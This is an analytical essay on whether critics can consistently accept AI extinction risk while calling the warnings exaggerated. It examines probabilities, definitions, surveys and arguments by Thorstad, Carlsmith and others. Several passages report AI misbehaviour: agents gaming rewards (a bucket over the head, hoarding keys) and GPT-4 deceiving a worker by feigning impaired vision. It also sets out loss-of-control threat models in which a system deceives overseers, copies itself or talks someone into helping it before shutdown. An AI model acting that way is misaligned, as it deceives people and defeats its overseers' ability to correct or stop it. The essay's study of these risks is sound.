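# Can one take AI extinction risk seriously and still call the warnings exaggerated?

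## The charge of contradiction and the terms it turns on

Many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies have warned that AI could one day escape human control or cause human extinction. Other people call these warnings exaggerated, a panic or a business strategy. Some of these critics also accept that the danger is real, and their opponents reply that nobody can consistently hold both views. The companies face a similar charge because they warn of extinction but keep building the technology.

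In June 2025 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused the four technology investors who host the All-In podcast of contradicting themselves. One of them, David Sacks, was then also the White House's adviser on AI. Mowshowitz objected that the hosts had said several times that AI poses an existential risk, but had spent much of the same conversation attacking the people who warn of one.

The recording supports both halves of the complaint. In All-In Podcast's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, Sacks said he saw "some nonzero risk" of AI growing into a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) beyond human control, and that he thought about this all the time. He also said such concerns "are being hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, said Anthropic, the company behind the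 Claude models, tends to issue safety warnings around the time it is raising money, and called this a very smart business strategy.

Written out as an argument, the charge runs:

1. The speaker accepts that AI might escape human control or end humanity.
2. Whoever accepts that such a danger is real must also accept that warnings about it are justified.
3. The speaker calls the warnings exaggerated, a panic or a business strategy.
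4. Warnings that deserve those names are not justified.
5. Therefore the speaker both accepts and denies that the warnings are justified.

A transcript can settle premises 1 and 3. People who agree about the transcript can still disagree about premise 2, because "might" can mean one chance in two or one in a million, and a warning can be right that a danger exists but greatly overstate how likely or how near it is. Premise 4 is also less certain than it looks, because a firm can profit from a true warning.

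Whether a critic contradicts himself also depends on which warnings he calls exaggerated. The podcast conversation began with a forecast about unemployment by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sacks first objected to the claim that half of white-collar jobs would vanish within two years. If he had stopped there, he could have accepted the danger from superintelligence without contradiction. But he then included superintelligence among the concerns he thought overblown, so Mowshowitz's objection does apply to what he said.

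Premise 1 is not true of some sceptics. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in his letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and likened the alarm to earlier panics over new technology. Even if he is wrong about the risk, this charge of contradiction does not apply to him.

### Companies that warn and build

The charge against the companies dates back at least to 2023, the year of their best-known joint warning. That year PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked why people who think their work threatens extinction don't "just stop." In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew a huge audience, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the same question spreading among lawmakers, investors and the general public. Current Affairs phrased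 it as a demand in the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

Sacks's critics compare two statements, which can be logically inconsistent if they cannot both be true. The companies' critics compare a statement with conduct. Building a data centre is neither true nor false, so it cannot contradict a statement. To judge the companies by the fact that they keep building, these critics must also assume that anyone who really thought this technology might kill everyone would stop making it.

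If that premise is true, the warning looks insincere. Vice leaned this way in 2023, when it called the joint warning fear-mongering by the people who profit from AI. A critic who thinks the executives mean what they say will instead call them reckless, and evidence for one accusation tends to count against the other. PC Gamer also anticipated the usual defence, that a careful developer is better than the less scrupulous ones who would carry on regardless. An executive who believes this can warn about AI and still build it without being insincere, whether or not the belief is correct. Even proof that the executives are hypocrites would not make the danger any smaller, just as a smoker who says that cigarettes cause cancer is still right.

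### Extinction, existential risk, loss of control and p(doom)

People on both sides use several terms interchangeably, though they mean different things. Extinction risk here means the chance that every human dies because of AI. Existential risk also includes any other permanent ruin of humanity's future, such as a lasting loss of power to machines. Surveys sometimes combine the two in one question. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a survey of AI researchers that asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10% to that question covers both outcomes, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

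Catastrophic loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes on a large scale and people cannot stop or correct them. Official definitions of "loss of control" alone differ on how serious the failure must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that its developer could not reliably switch off for an afternoon would meet the European definition but fall well short of the report's.

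The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but people rarely mean the same catastrophe, and Axios calls "doom" a catch-all. Axios reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Amodei gave a figure of 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Because these estimates don't all cover the same outcome and time frame, they can't be used to rank the three men by pessimism.

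Some forecasts also give a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. In a post that Axios quotes, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control *if* people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of making AI pursue what its developers intend. A reader who thinks nobody will build superintelligence soon could agree with this forecast and still have a low p(doom).

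### How people could lose control, and what might follow

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish a passive route to loss of control from an active one. On the passive route, people hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors do so and because the systems seem to decide well. The decisions then become too complex or opaque for human oversight to be practical, even though no AI system has resisted it. On the active route, an AI system works against oversight. The theoretical case for expecting this rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps are useful for almost any goal. An agent will usually achieve more of its goal if it has more resources, keeps running and meets no interference. A system whose goal differs from what its developers intended could therefore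 resist correction without anything like malice. To succeed, it would need abilities such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other machines.

Neither route has to kill everyone. After a passive loss of control, people might live on, perhaps in comfort, with no real say over their future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios of varying severity, which some experts think could extend to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. One scheme that Uuk and colleagues describe grades such events by how much harm they do and how hard it is to interrupt the consequences, so a severe episode that people manage to end counts as "bounded". Christiano predicted a permanent loss of control and added that "most people could die", which would be an unprecedented disaster but not extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control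 through sufficient disruption alone, without AI gaining it. Any of these outcomes would lead to extinction only if something then killed the survivors or made the world unliveable for them.

AI could also cause extinction without anyone losing control of it. A group that wanted to kill on a vast scale might use a perfectly obedient system to design a biological weapon, and Axios lists such misuse among the paths that "doom" covers. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, since people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out. Showing that machines will not turn on their makers therefore answers only part of the worry about extinction.

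### The 2023 statement

Both charges most often refer to a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories say that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority", as it is for other threats to whole societies, among them pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported that the statement had 22 words and more than 350 signatories.

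Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the statement. So did the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Amodei), three leading AI companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the leaders of Meta did not sign. The center kept the sentence short to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show experts who took them seriously how many others did too.

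The sentence is so short that it names a priority without giving a probability, date, mechanism or policy. Calling a harm a priority means that it deserves effort, which depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, and how much action could achieve. Two people could therefore sign in good faith even if their estimates of the danger differed a thousandfold. Yet the headline of the center's own press release put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which most readers would take as a claim about the size of the risk.

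Within two days, one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, objected in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as saying that the world should put as much effort into AI risk as into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". Schneier conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Still, he could endorse the priority and reject the probability that newspapers inferred from it. A critic like Sacks can do the reverse, admitting a nonzero risk but denying that it belongs beside nuclear war on a list of global priorities.

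### Four questions inside one quarrel

Arguments about AI warnings mix together four questions: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what anyone should do about it, and why a particular person is warning of it. Sacks touched on all four within about half an hour of the All-In Podcast episode.

He declined to give a figure for existential risk but placed it well below the chance, perhaps 30%, that China wins the AI race. He compared only how likely the two outcomes are, not how bad they would be. A less likely harm can deserve more effort if it is much worse or cannot be undone.

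Sacks's complaint about missing evidence is also different from a claim that the probability is low. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of traits that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception, in systems available up to mid-2025, roughly when the episode appeared. They judged the evidence "weakly plausible", and they stress that the label grades the quality and direction of the evidence and does not estimate a probability. The main weakness was that the tests used artificial settings, so their results may not carry over to real use. If Sacks meant that nothing supported the concern, he was wrong even then. If he meant that the evidence fell short of the alarm, his view is somewhat defensible given the review, though only for systems that newer ones have since overtaken.

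On policy, Sacks argued that the Biden administration's AI rules would not have prevented the worst outcomes and that heavy regulation would hand the lead to China. Someone could think catastrophe is highly probable and still agree with him about those rules. Others object to the priority given to existential risk. The computer scientist Deborah Raji, quoted in Vice, asked why something must count as an existential risk in order to matter. Her objection is about which problems get attention, and it leaves open how large the risk is.

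Fear-mongering means spreading alarm for gain or effect, so calling a warning fear-mongering is a charge about the speaker's motive and does not by itself measure the danger. The hosts disagreed about that charge. When Palihapitiya suggested that Anthropic's people believe in the risk only when they are raising money, Sacks replied that he thought they believed it all the time; his own suspicion was that frightened citizens would give government more power. Alexander lists other motives that critics attribute to the companies: advertising how capable the product is, distracting from present harms, and regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes the rules to serve itself, for instance by burdening smaller rivals.

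*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, replies that nobody can find out whether AI is dangerous by arguing over executives' schemes. That is correct about the danger itself, but most listeners cannot check the technical argument and have to decide how far to trust the person making it. A motive to exaggerate is a fair reason for them to give the warning less weight and to look for the same warning from people who have nothing to sell.

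## When the claims conflict and when they do not

Suppose a speaker assigns probability p to some AI catastrophe, and the people warning of it assign probability q. On the plainest reading, someone who calls the warnings exaggerated means that q is higher than p. If the people warning of the catastrophe say 25%, a critic who says 20%, 2% or one in a million can consistently call the warnings exaggerated. Someone who grants that the danger is real is strictly committed only to a p above zero. The two claims are therefore compatible whenever p is between zero and q.

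The critic still has to say whose warnings they mean, because the people giving them disagree with one another. A critic who puts the risk at 5% can call a forecast of 25% exaggerated, but not a forecast of 3%. Some critics may instead mean that the people giving warnings put the date too early, describe the outcome as worse than it would be, or express more confidence than the evidence supports. A critic can make any of these complaints and still think the risk is real.

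Fear-mongering is a charge about motive, so it is consistent with any probability of extinction. A critic can think a company's warning is both cynical and true without contradiction.

A speaker contradicts himself if he says that the risk is serious and then uses "exaggerated" to mean that it is practically zero. His beliefs can also conflict with his opposition to acting on the risk. Most people hold some rule, seldom spelled out, about how likely and how bad a harm must be to justify a given response. If a speaker's estimate of the probability of extinction is high enough to justify action under his own rule, and he opposes acting anyway, he has to give up the estimate, the rule or the opposition. Opponents often show only that his estimate would justify action under their rule, which does not make him inconsistent.

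### What a 2% risk amounts to

Suppose a warner puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. By the sceptic's estimate, the warner exaggerates the risk about twelvefold. Yet with roughly 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance that everyone dies comes to 164 million expected deaths (2% of 8.2 billion). This figure is an average, weighted by probability, of two outcomes: everyone dies or nobody does. It lets people compare an unlikely disaster with a smaller but more certain one. A policy that cut the risk by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, would save 16.4 million lives in expectation.

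| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.05 billion | 205 million |
| 2% | 164 million | 16.4 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | about 8 |

The last row matters because its probability also counts as "nonzero." Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred million can truthfully say the risk isn't zero and still ignore it, because 80 expected deaths would not justify much regulation of a worldwide industry. Admitting "some risk" therefore reveals little until the speaker gives at least a rough estimate, and an estimate of 2% would be a major concession.

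Whether the 2% sceptic must support the policy depends on the harm it would do. If it would also delay new medicines and so cause 20 million deaths, a person who only wants to minimise expected deaths would back it at a 25% risk of extinction, where it would save an expected 205 million lives, and reject it at 2%, where it would save 16.4 million. The warner and the sceptic would then reach opposite conclusions from the same rule, and neither would be inconsistent. The break-even probability is the number of lives lost to the delay divided by the number the policy would save if extinction were otherwise certain, which is 20 million over 820 million, or about 2.4%. If the delay caused only 5 million deaths, the break-even point would drop to about 0.6%, and a 2% sceptic who accepted this rule and these figures but still opposed the policy would be inconsistent.

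Few people in public life reason this explicitly, and some reject the rule. A libertarian may hold that the state should not restrict research because of a speculative danger, whatever the result of the calculation. The arithmetic alone doesn't make her inconsistent, though one could fairly ask whether she applies the same principle to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses.

### Doubting extinction and fearing loss of control

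A sceptic about extinction may still be very worried about AI. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 10%, and the chance that such a loss would cause extinction at 20%. That implies a 2% chance of extinction by this route and an 8% chance of a catastrophic loss of control that some people survive. This person can call a 25% extinction forecast exaggerated and still rank loss of control above every other problem in technology policy.

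This person's estimate of "existential risk" depends on how the term is defined. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose using it mainly for extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. The estimate is 2% under that definition, but could be as high as 10% under the broader one, which includes a lasting loss of power to machines.

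The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a well-known argument with the same structure and more steps, which David Thorstad sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Its six steps are that by 2070 (1) people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost, (2) they will have strong incentives to do so, (3) building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith treats each step as conditional on the ones before it, so readers can multiply their own probabilities to get a total. Two readers can both think every step more likely than not and still reach totals that differ more than fivefold. One who gives each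 step 80% gets 26%, and one who gives each 60% gets just under 5%.

One can even accept every step except the last, that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad lists philosophers who question this step, for example because they don't think adding happy people makes the world better. On that view, the loss of future generations doesn't count, but the deaths of the 8.2 billion people already alive still do. The view therefore would not justify calling the warnings exaggerated for someone who accepts a high probability of a violent end.

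### Disagreements that vanish when people state their terms

Two people can also appear to disagree about the size of the risk when they hold the same view, often because they have different deadlines in mind. A constant 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year gives about 2% over ten years and nearly 14% by 2100. Someone thinking only of the ten-year figure might call the 2100 figure a sevenfold exaggeration, though both follow from the same annual estimate.

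Conditional estimates cause the same trouble. A researcher might say there is a 50% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, but think there is only a 4% chance that anyone will build it within the period under discussion. If nothing else could cause the catastrophe, her overall probability is 2%. A critic who hears "50%" without the "if" will think she is wildly pessimistic, even if his own estimate is also 2%.

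A less obvious condition is what people do in response to the danger. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by two computer scientists, gave the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, people would try to divert it and might well succeed, so the overall chance of extinction could be close to zero even though people would still need to divert it. For asteroids, a forecaster can give the risk without human action. The commenter thought AI has no such baseline, because there is no AI without human action, and because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. The commenter's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, since a forecaster can specify the response they assume, such as safety work continuing at its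 present level, though few headline figures come with such a note.

A sceptic may put the risk of extinction from AI at 2% because he trusts people to take precautions, while a warner puts it at 25% on the assumption that they take none. The two could agree completely, since their figures rest on different assumptions. The sceptic would then have a poor reason to attack the warning, because his own low figure depends on people heeding it.

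The word "existential" also causes confusion. Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate use it loosely. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as interchangeable when he criticised the focus on them, and Yoshua Bengio seemed to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms when he warned of them. In everyday English, the word is used even more loosely. An illustrator who calls AI an existential threat to her profession is talking about lost jobs. A politician can agree with her and, a month later, call extinction warnings hysterical without having changed his mind.

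### What "exaggerated" suggests to a listener

A speaker can be consistent and still mislead people. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only that his English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The letter contains no criticism, but readers would gather that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. It arises because listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, and so is giving as much relevant information as the occasion calls for.

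People usually call AI warnings exaggerated when they are discussing what to do about AI, so listeners take the remark as a comment on whether to act. They also expect a speaker who thinks the remaining risk justifies action to say so, since that would be the most useful thing to add. If he doesn't, they conclude that he thinks no action is needed. If he in fact believes there is a 2% chance of extinction and favours strict safety rules, he has misled them without saying anything false. This is a rhetorical inconsistency, in which all of a speaker's claims can be true but one suggests something that another contradicts.

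Grice also gave a test that separates such cases from real contradictions. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as in "The warnings are exaggerated, but even the true risk calls for strict rules". No added words can make "the risk is serious, and it is practically zero" consistent. It is therefore fair to ask a critic whether he would accept the extra clause. If he would, he was only unclear. If he refuses because he thinks nothing need be done, his listeners understood him correctly, and he has to defend that conclusion from his own p and his own rule.

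People can also infer more from a bare number than it states. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think that figure is about a thousand times too high for the label. Axios says that inside an AI lab "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Someone who warns of extinction, knowing how outsiders will hear the number, and leaves out the uncertainty can be criticised on the same grounds as a sceptic who leaves out the 2%.

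### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some critics accept a small probability of extinction but deny that it makes the danger a high priority. One argument for their position starts from a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying. But the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until it outweighs the improbability. If Pascal maximises expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability), he then has to hand over the wallet. Philosophers call the view that accepts such conclusions fanaticism. It holds that however good a certain benefit is and however tiny a probability is, some prize is large enough to make the gamble on it better.

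Some arguments about extinction do multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom puts the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ lives, nearly all of them future ones. Lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, would then be worth at least 100 million lives. A reply to Thorstad, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, uses much larger numbers. It supposes a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, which gives 10⁴⁸ in expectation, so reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ creates 10²⁸ extra lives. Even if Thorstad showed that such efforts are a hundred times less valuable than people think, the result would hardly change. A critic of fanaticism would object to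 exactly this, because no practical consideration could ever count against a number of that size.

The objection is much weaker against the 2% in the worked example, because that sum included only people now alive and 2% is not a tiny probability. It isn't fanatical for homeowners to insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. It also isn't fanatical for one researcher to work on the problem when she can change the odds only very slightly, because the contributions of many researchers add up, as votes do. A critic who invokes Pascal's mugging against AI warnings in general must first dispute p by arguing that the probability is minute.

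### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the warners that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously be a top priority for society. With billions of lives at stake, they write, even a 1% chance would have drastic consequences for policy, such as far higher spending on safety and perhaps a halt to AI development. But they object that nobody has good grounds for any such figure.

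A forecaster could base an estimate of AI extinction risk on past records, theory or personal judgement. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything like human extinction by AI. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also work out from nuclear tests how much energy it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it. That leaves personal judgement, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

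Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust about rare events. Imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is equally good except that she never goes below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. To be reasonably sure of telling the two apart by their scores, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a further upward bias because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers.

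These points seriously weaken the case for precise figures, but they do not supply a lower one. Without a p he trusts, a critic cannot strictly say that q is higher than p. He can only say that q lacks support, and an unsupported figure may turn out to be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this when they write that even the more cautious forecasts may be vast overestimates and that nobody can know for sure.

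They base their policy advice on the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the risk estimates behind them. They favour policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would make existential risk worse. Another reader asked in the comments how they can be confident that restrictions would increase a risk that is so hard to estimate, and why policies should have to work well if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The second question seems to me harder to answer, because a government that waits for a reliable estimate is meanwhile acting as if the risk were small.

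### A probability far below 1%

Thorstad takes the opposite approach and disputes the probability itself. *Blog update* (2023) introduces his series "Exaggerating the Risks", in which he looks for places where effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation, have overstated the dangers to humanity. He shares many of their philosophical views, and accepts or is sympathetic to maximising expected value and even fanaticism. When a reader praised the series, he replied that a 1% chance of literal extinction this century should be frightening enough to change people's lives. He therefore agrees that a risk of that size would call for a serious response, and avoids contradiction by arguing that the risk is much smaller.

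In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a post on biological threats, Thorstad examined the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in thirty chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. He found familiar facts about laboratory leaks and weapons programmes in Ord's arguments, but little to connect them to a disaster on that scale. He also complained that people who stress how many future humans there could be seldom stress that a probability can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. One commenter, Steven Byrnes, thought some of this was misleading. Thorstad had remarked that ten thousand repeats of COVID-19 would not produce a single existential catastrophe, and Byrnes answered that we should imagine ten thousand different pandemics, some of them far deadlier.

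In his 2026 paper, Thorstad applies the same scrutiny to instrumental convergence. He agrees that power often helps an agent reach its goals. But money would help him with many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument leads to catastrophe only if AI agents want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned but wouldn't pose that kind of threat.

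Thorstad finds the usual evidence too weak for such a strong claim. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. These were very simple systems, and he argues that language models understand human instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on sensible moral grounds.

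Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain mathematical sense, keeping options open is better than being shut down under most sets of goals. He replies that counting possible goals gives little evidence about which ones a trained agent will have. He gives the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the road. There are many more ways to wrong her than to help her, but that doesn't make him likely to rob her.

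His account of how much the argument assumes is persuasive, but his evidence that modern systems are safer is weaker, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, told to get past a website's check for robots by hiring a human, pretended to have impaired vision so that the worker would help. Neither this example nor the bucket is anywhere near a wish to rule the world, but the test does show a fluent model choosing a dishonest method that its instructions had not mentioned.

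A gap in an argument for a catastrophe does not show that the catastrophe is improbable, so an estimate like 10⁻¹⁰ would need separate support. If Thorstad is right, one common reason for assigning a high probability to catastrophe fails, and a reader who relied on it should lower their estimate. How far depends on their other beliefs, including how likely they think it is that people will misuse AI or voluntarily hand over control to it, since neither requires an AI that seeks power.

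### Other harms first

The Brookings commentary, from a Washington think tank, accepts the danger and disputes only its urgency. It says that aligning superintelligence is an unsolved problem and that building such systems before making progress on it would be extremely risky. But it advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their limited time and money on more pressing AI harms, because the technology that could threaten humanity seemed remote. A person can consistently think that a danger is real, that someone must eventually deal with it, and that other work should come first.

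The advice depended on a factual premise, however. In July 2025 Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. It also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. By September 2026 Axios was reporting breathtaking advances in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research, so the premise about research has failed. Someone who still defends the 2025 ranking on that ground is inconsistent, because Brookings itself said that protective measures would become necessary as AI moved towards general intelligence.

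Saying that superintelligence is far off does not fully answer the warnings. If making it safe takes twenty years of research and the technology is fifteen years away, the work should have started five years ago. Brookings assumed there was "plenty of time" without estimating how long the work would take.

One can hold a similar view without forecasting when superintelligence will arrive. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives while existing models already need urgent governance. Deborah Raji's objection is also about which problems get attention.

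A stronger version holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and reconstruct it from critics' articles and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. In their reconstruction, such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The argument is that these effects take effort away from problems such as biased algorithms and misinformation.

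They find little evidence that talk of extinction caused these things. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the worry. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. They admit there are some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data helps with present harms but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

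Their evidence shows that attention to present harms survived, but not how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Even if the warnings were proven to distract people, that would have no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. A critic can therefore make this complaint at any value of p, but has to weigh the harm of distraction against the harm the warnings might prevent, which is large at a p of 2%.

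### Relying on people to step in

Other critics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but trust people to prevent the worst. Swoboda and colleagues examine two arguments of this sort. In one, based on human frailty, critics claim that AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, malicious or bad at regulating it. They conclude that society should work on those failings, which it has good reason to do anyway, and needn't spend much on scenarios in which machines take over. But someone has to study those scenarios to find out which failings would matter. And if every possible AI disaster counts as a human failing because some person could have prevented it, the advice to reduce human failings gives no practical guidance.

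The other argument is that people would have many chances to intervene. They could decline to build a superintelligence, refuse to give it weapons, keep it dependent on human labour for power and chips, or switch it off. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn it off, though by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. Swoboda and colleagues think most of these chances would be of little use once a superintelligence existed. By definition it would be better than people at persuasion and planning, so it could copy itself elsewhere or talk someone into helping it before anyone switched it off. Their reply assumes a very capable system and is weaker if the system is only somewhat more capable than its operators.

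The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". For that to work, people would have to recognise a dangerous system before completing it, and competing companies would have to hold back together. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, and note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for that institute, so the group is not disinterested, but the labs' refusal is on record.

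The argument also assumes that people who can prevent a disaster will do so. Governments and companies would probably give up a profitable technology only if they believed the danger was serious. A critic who relies on Pinker's remedy therefore has good reason to correct the warnings where they are wrong, but not to want people to ignore them.

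## What surveys and forecasts say about the size of the risk

Nobody can measure the danger from AI directly, so the best available way to judge whether a warning is exaggerated is to compare it with the opinions of people who study AI or have a record of good forecasts, provided they all answer the same question. The comparison can't prove a warning false, but it shows how far the warning departs from what most informed people believe.

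### The latest expert forecasts

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists it surveys regularly, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

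Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people but could leave billions alive, so this 10% is not a 10% chance of extinction. It also depends on rapid progress, and some readers misunderstood how likely the panel thought that was. An early LEAP report gave 23% for the rapid scenario, but this was the panellists' guess at how many of them would later pick that scenario as the best match for events. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, as the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows. Without a probability for rapid progress, one can only say that the panel's overall forecast presumably lies between 2% and 10%.

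"Expert" has a broad meaning here. The 277 experts in an earlier round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The published summary of the 2026 round gives medians without a spread, but the panellists are known to disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) traced about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

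### Experts who hold both views

One survey comes close to directly testing whether the two views contradict each other. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

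The averages show the same overlap. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents from industry averaged 3.57 on the first statement and 3.71 on the second, so as a group they leaned towards agreeing with both, as did academics. Only the safety researchers, about ten people, disagreed with the first and agreed with the second, averaging 1.57 and 4.71. Neither statement mentions extinction or gives a number, so a respondent who agreed with both could easily mean that some catastrophic risk deserves researchers' attention but that the public discussion goes further than the risk warrants.

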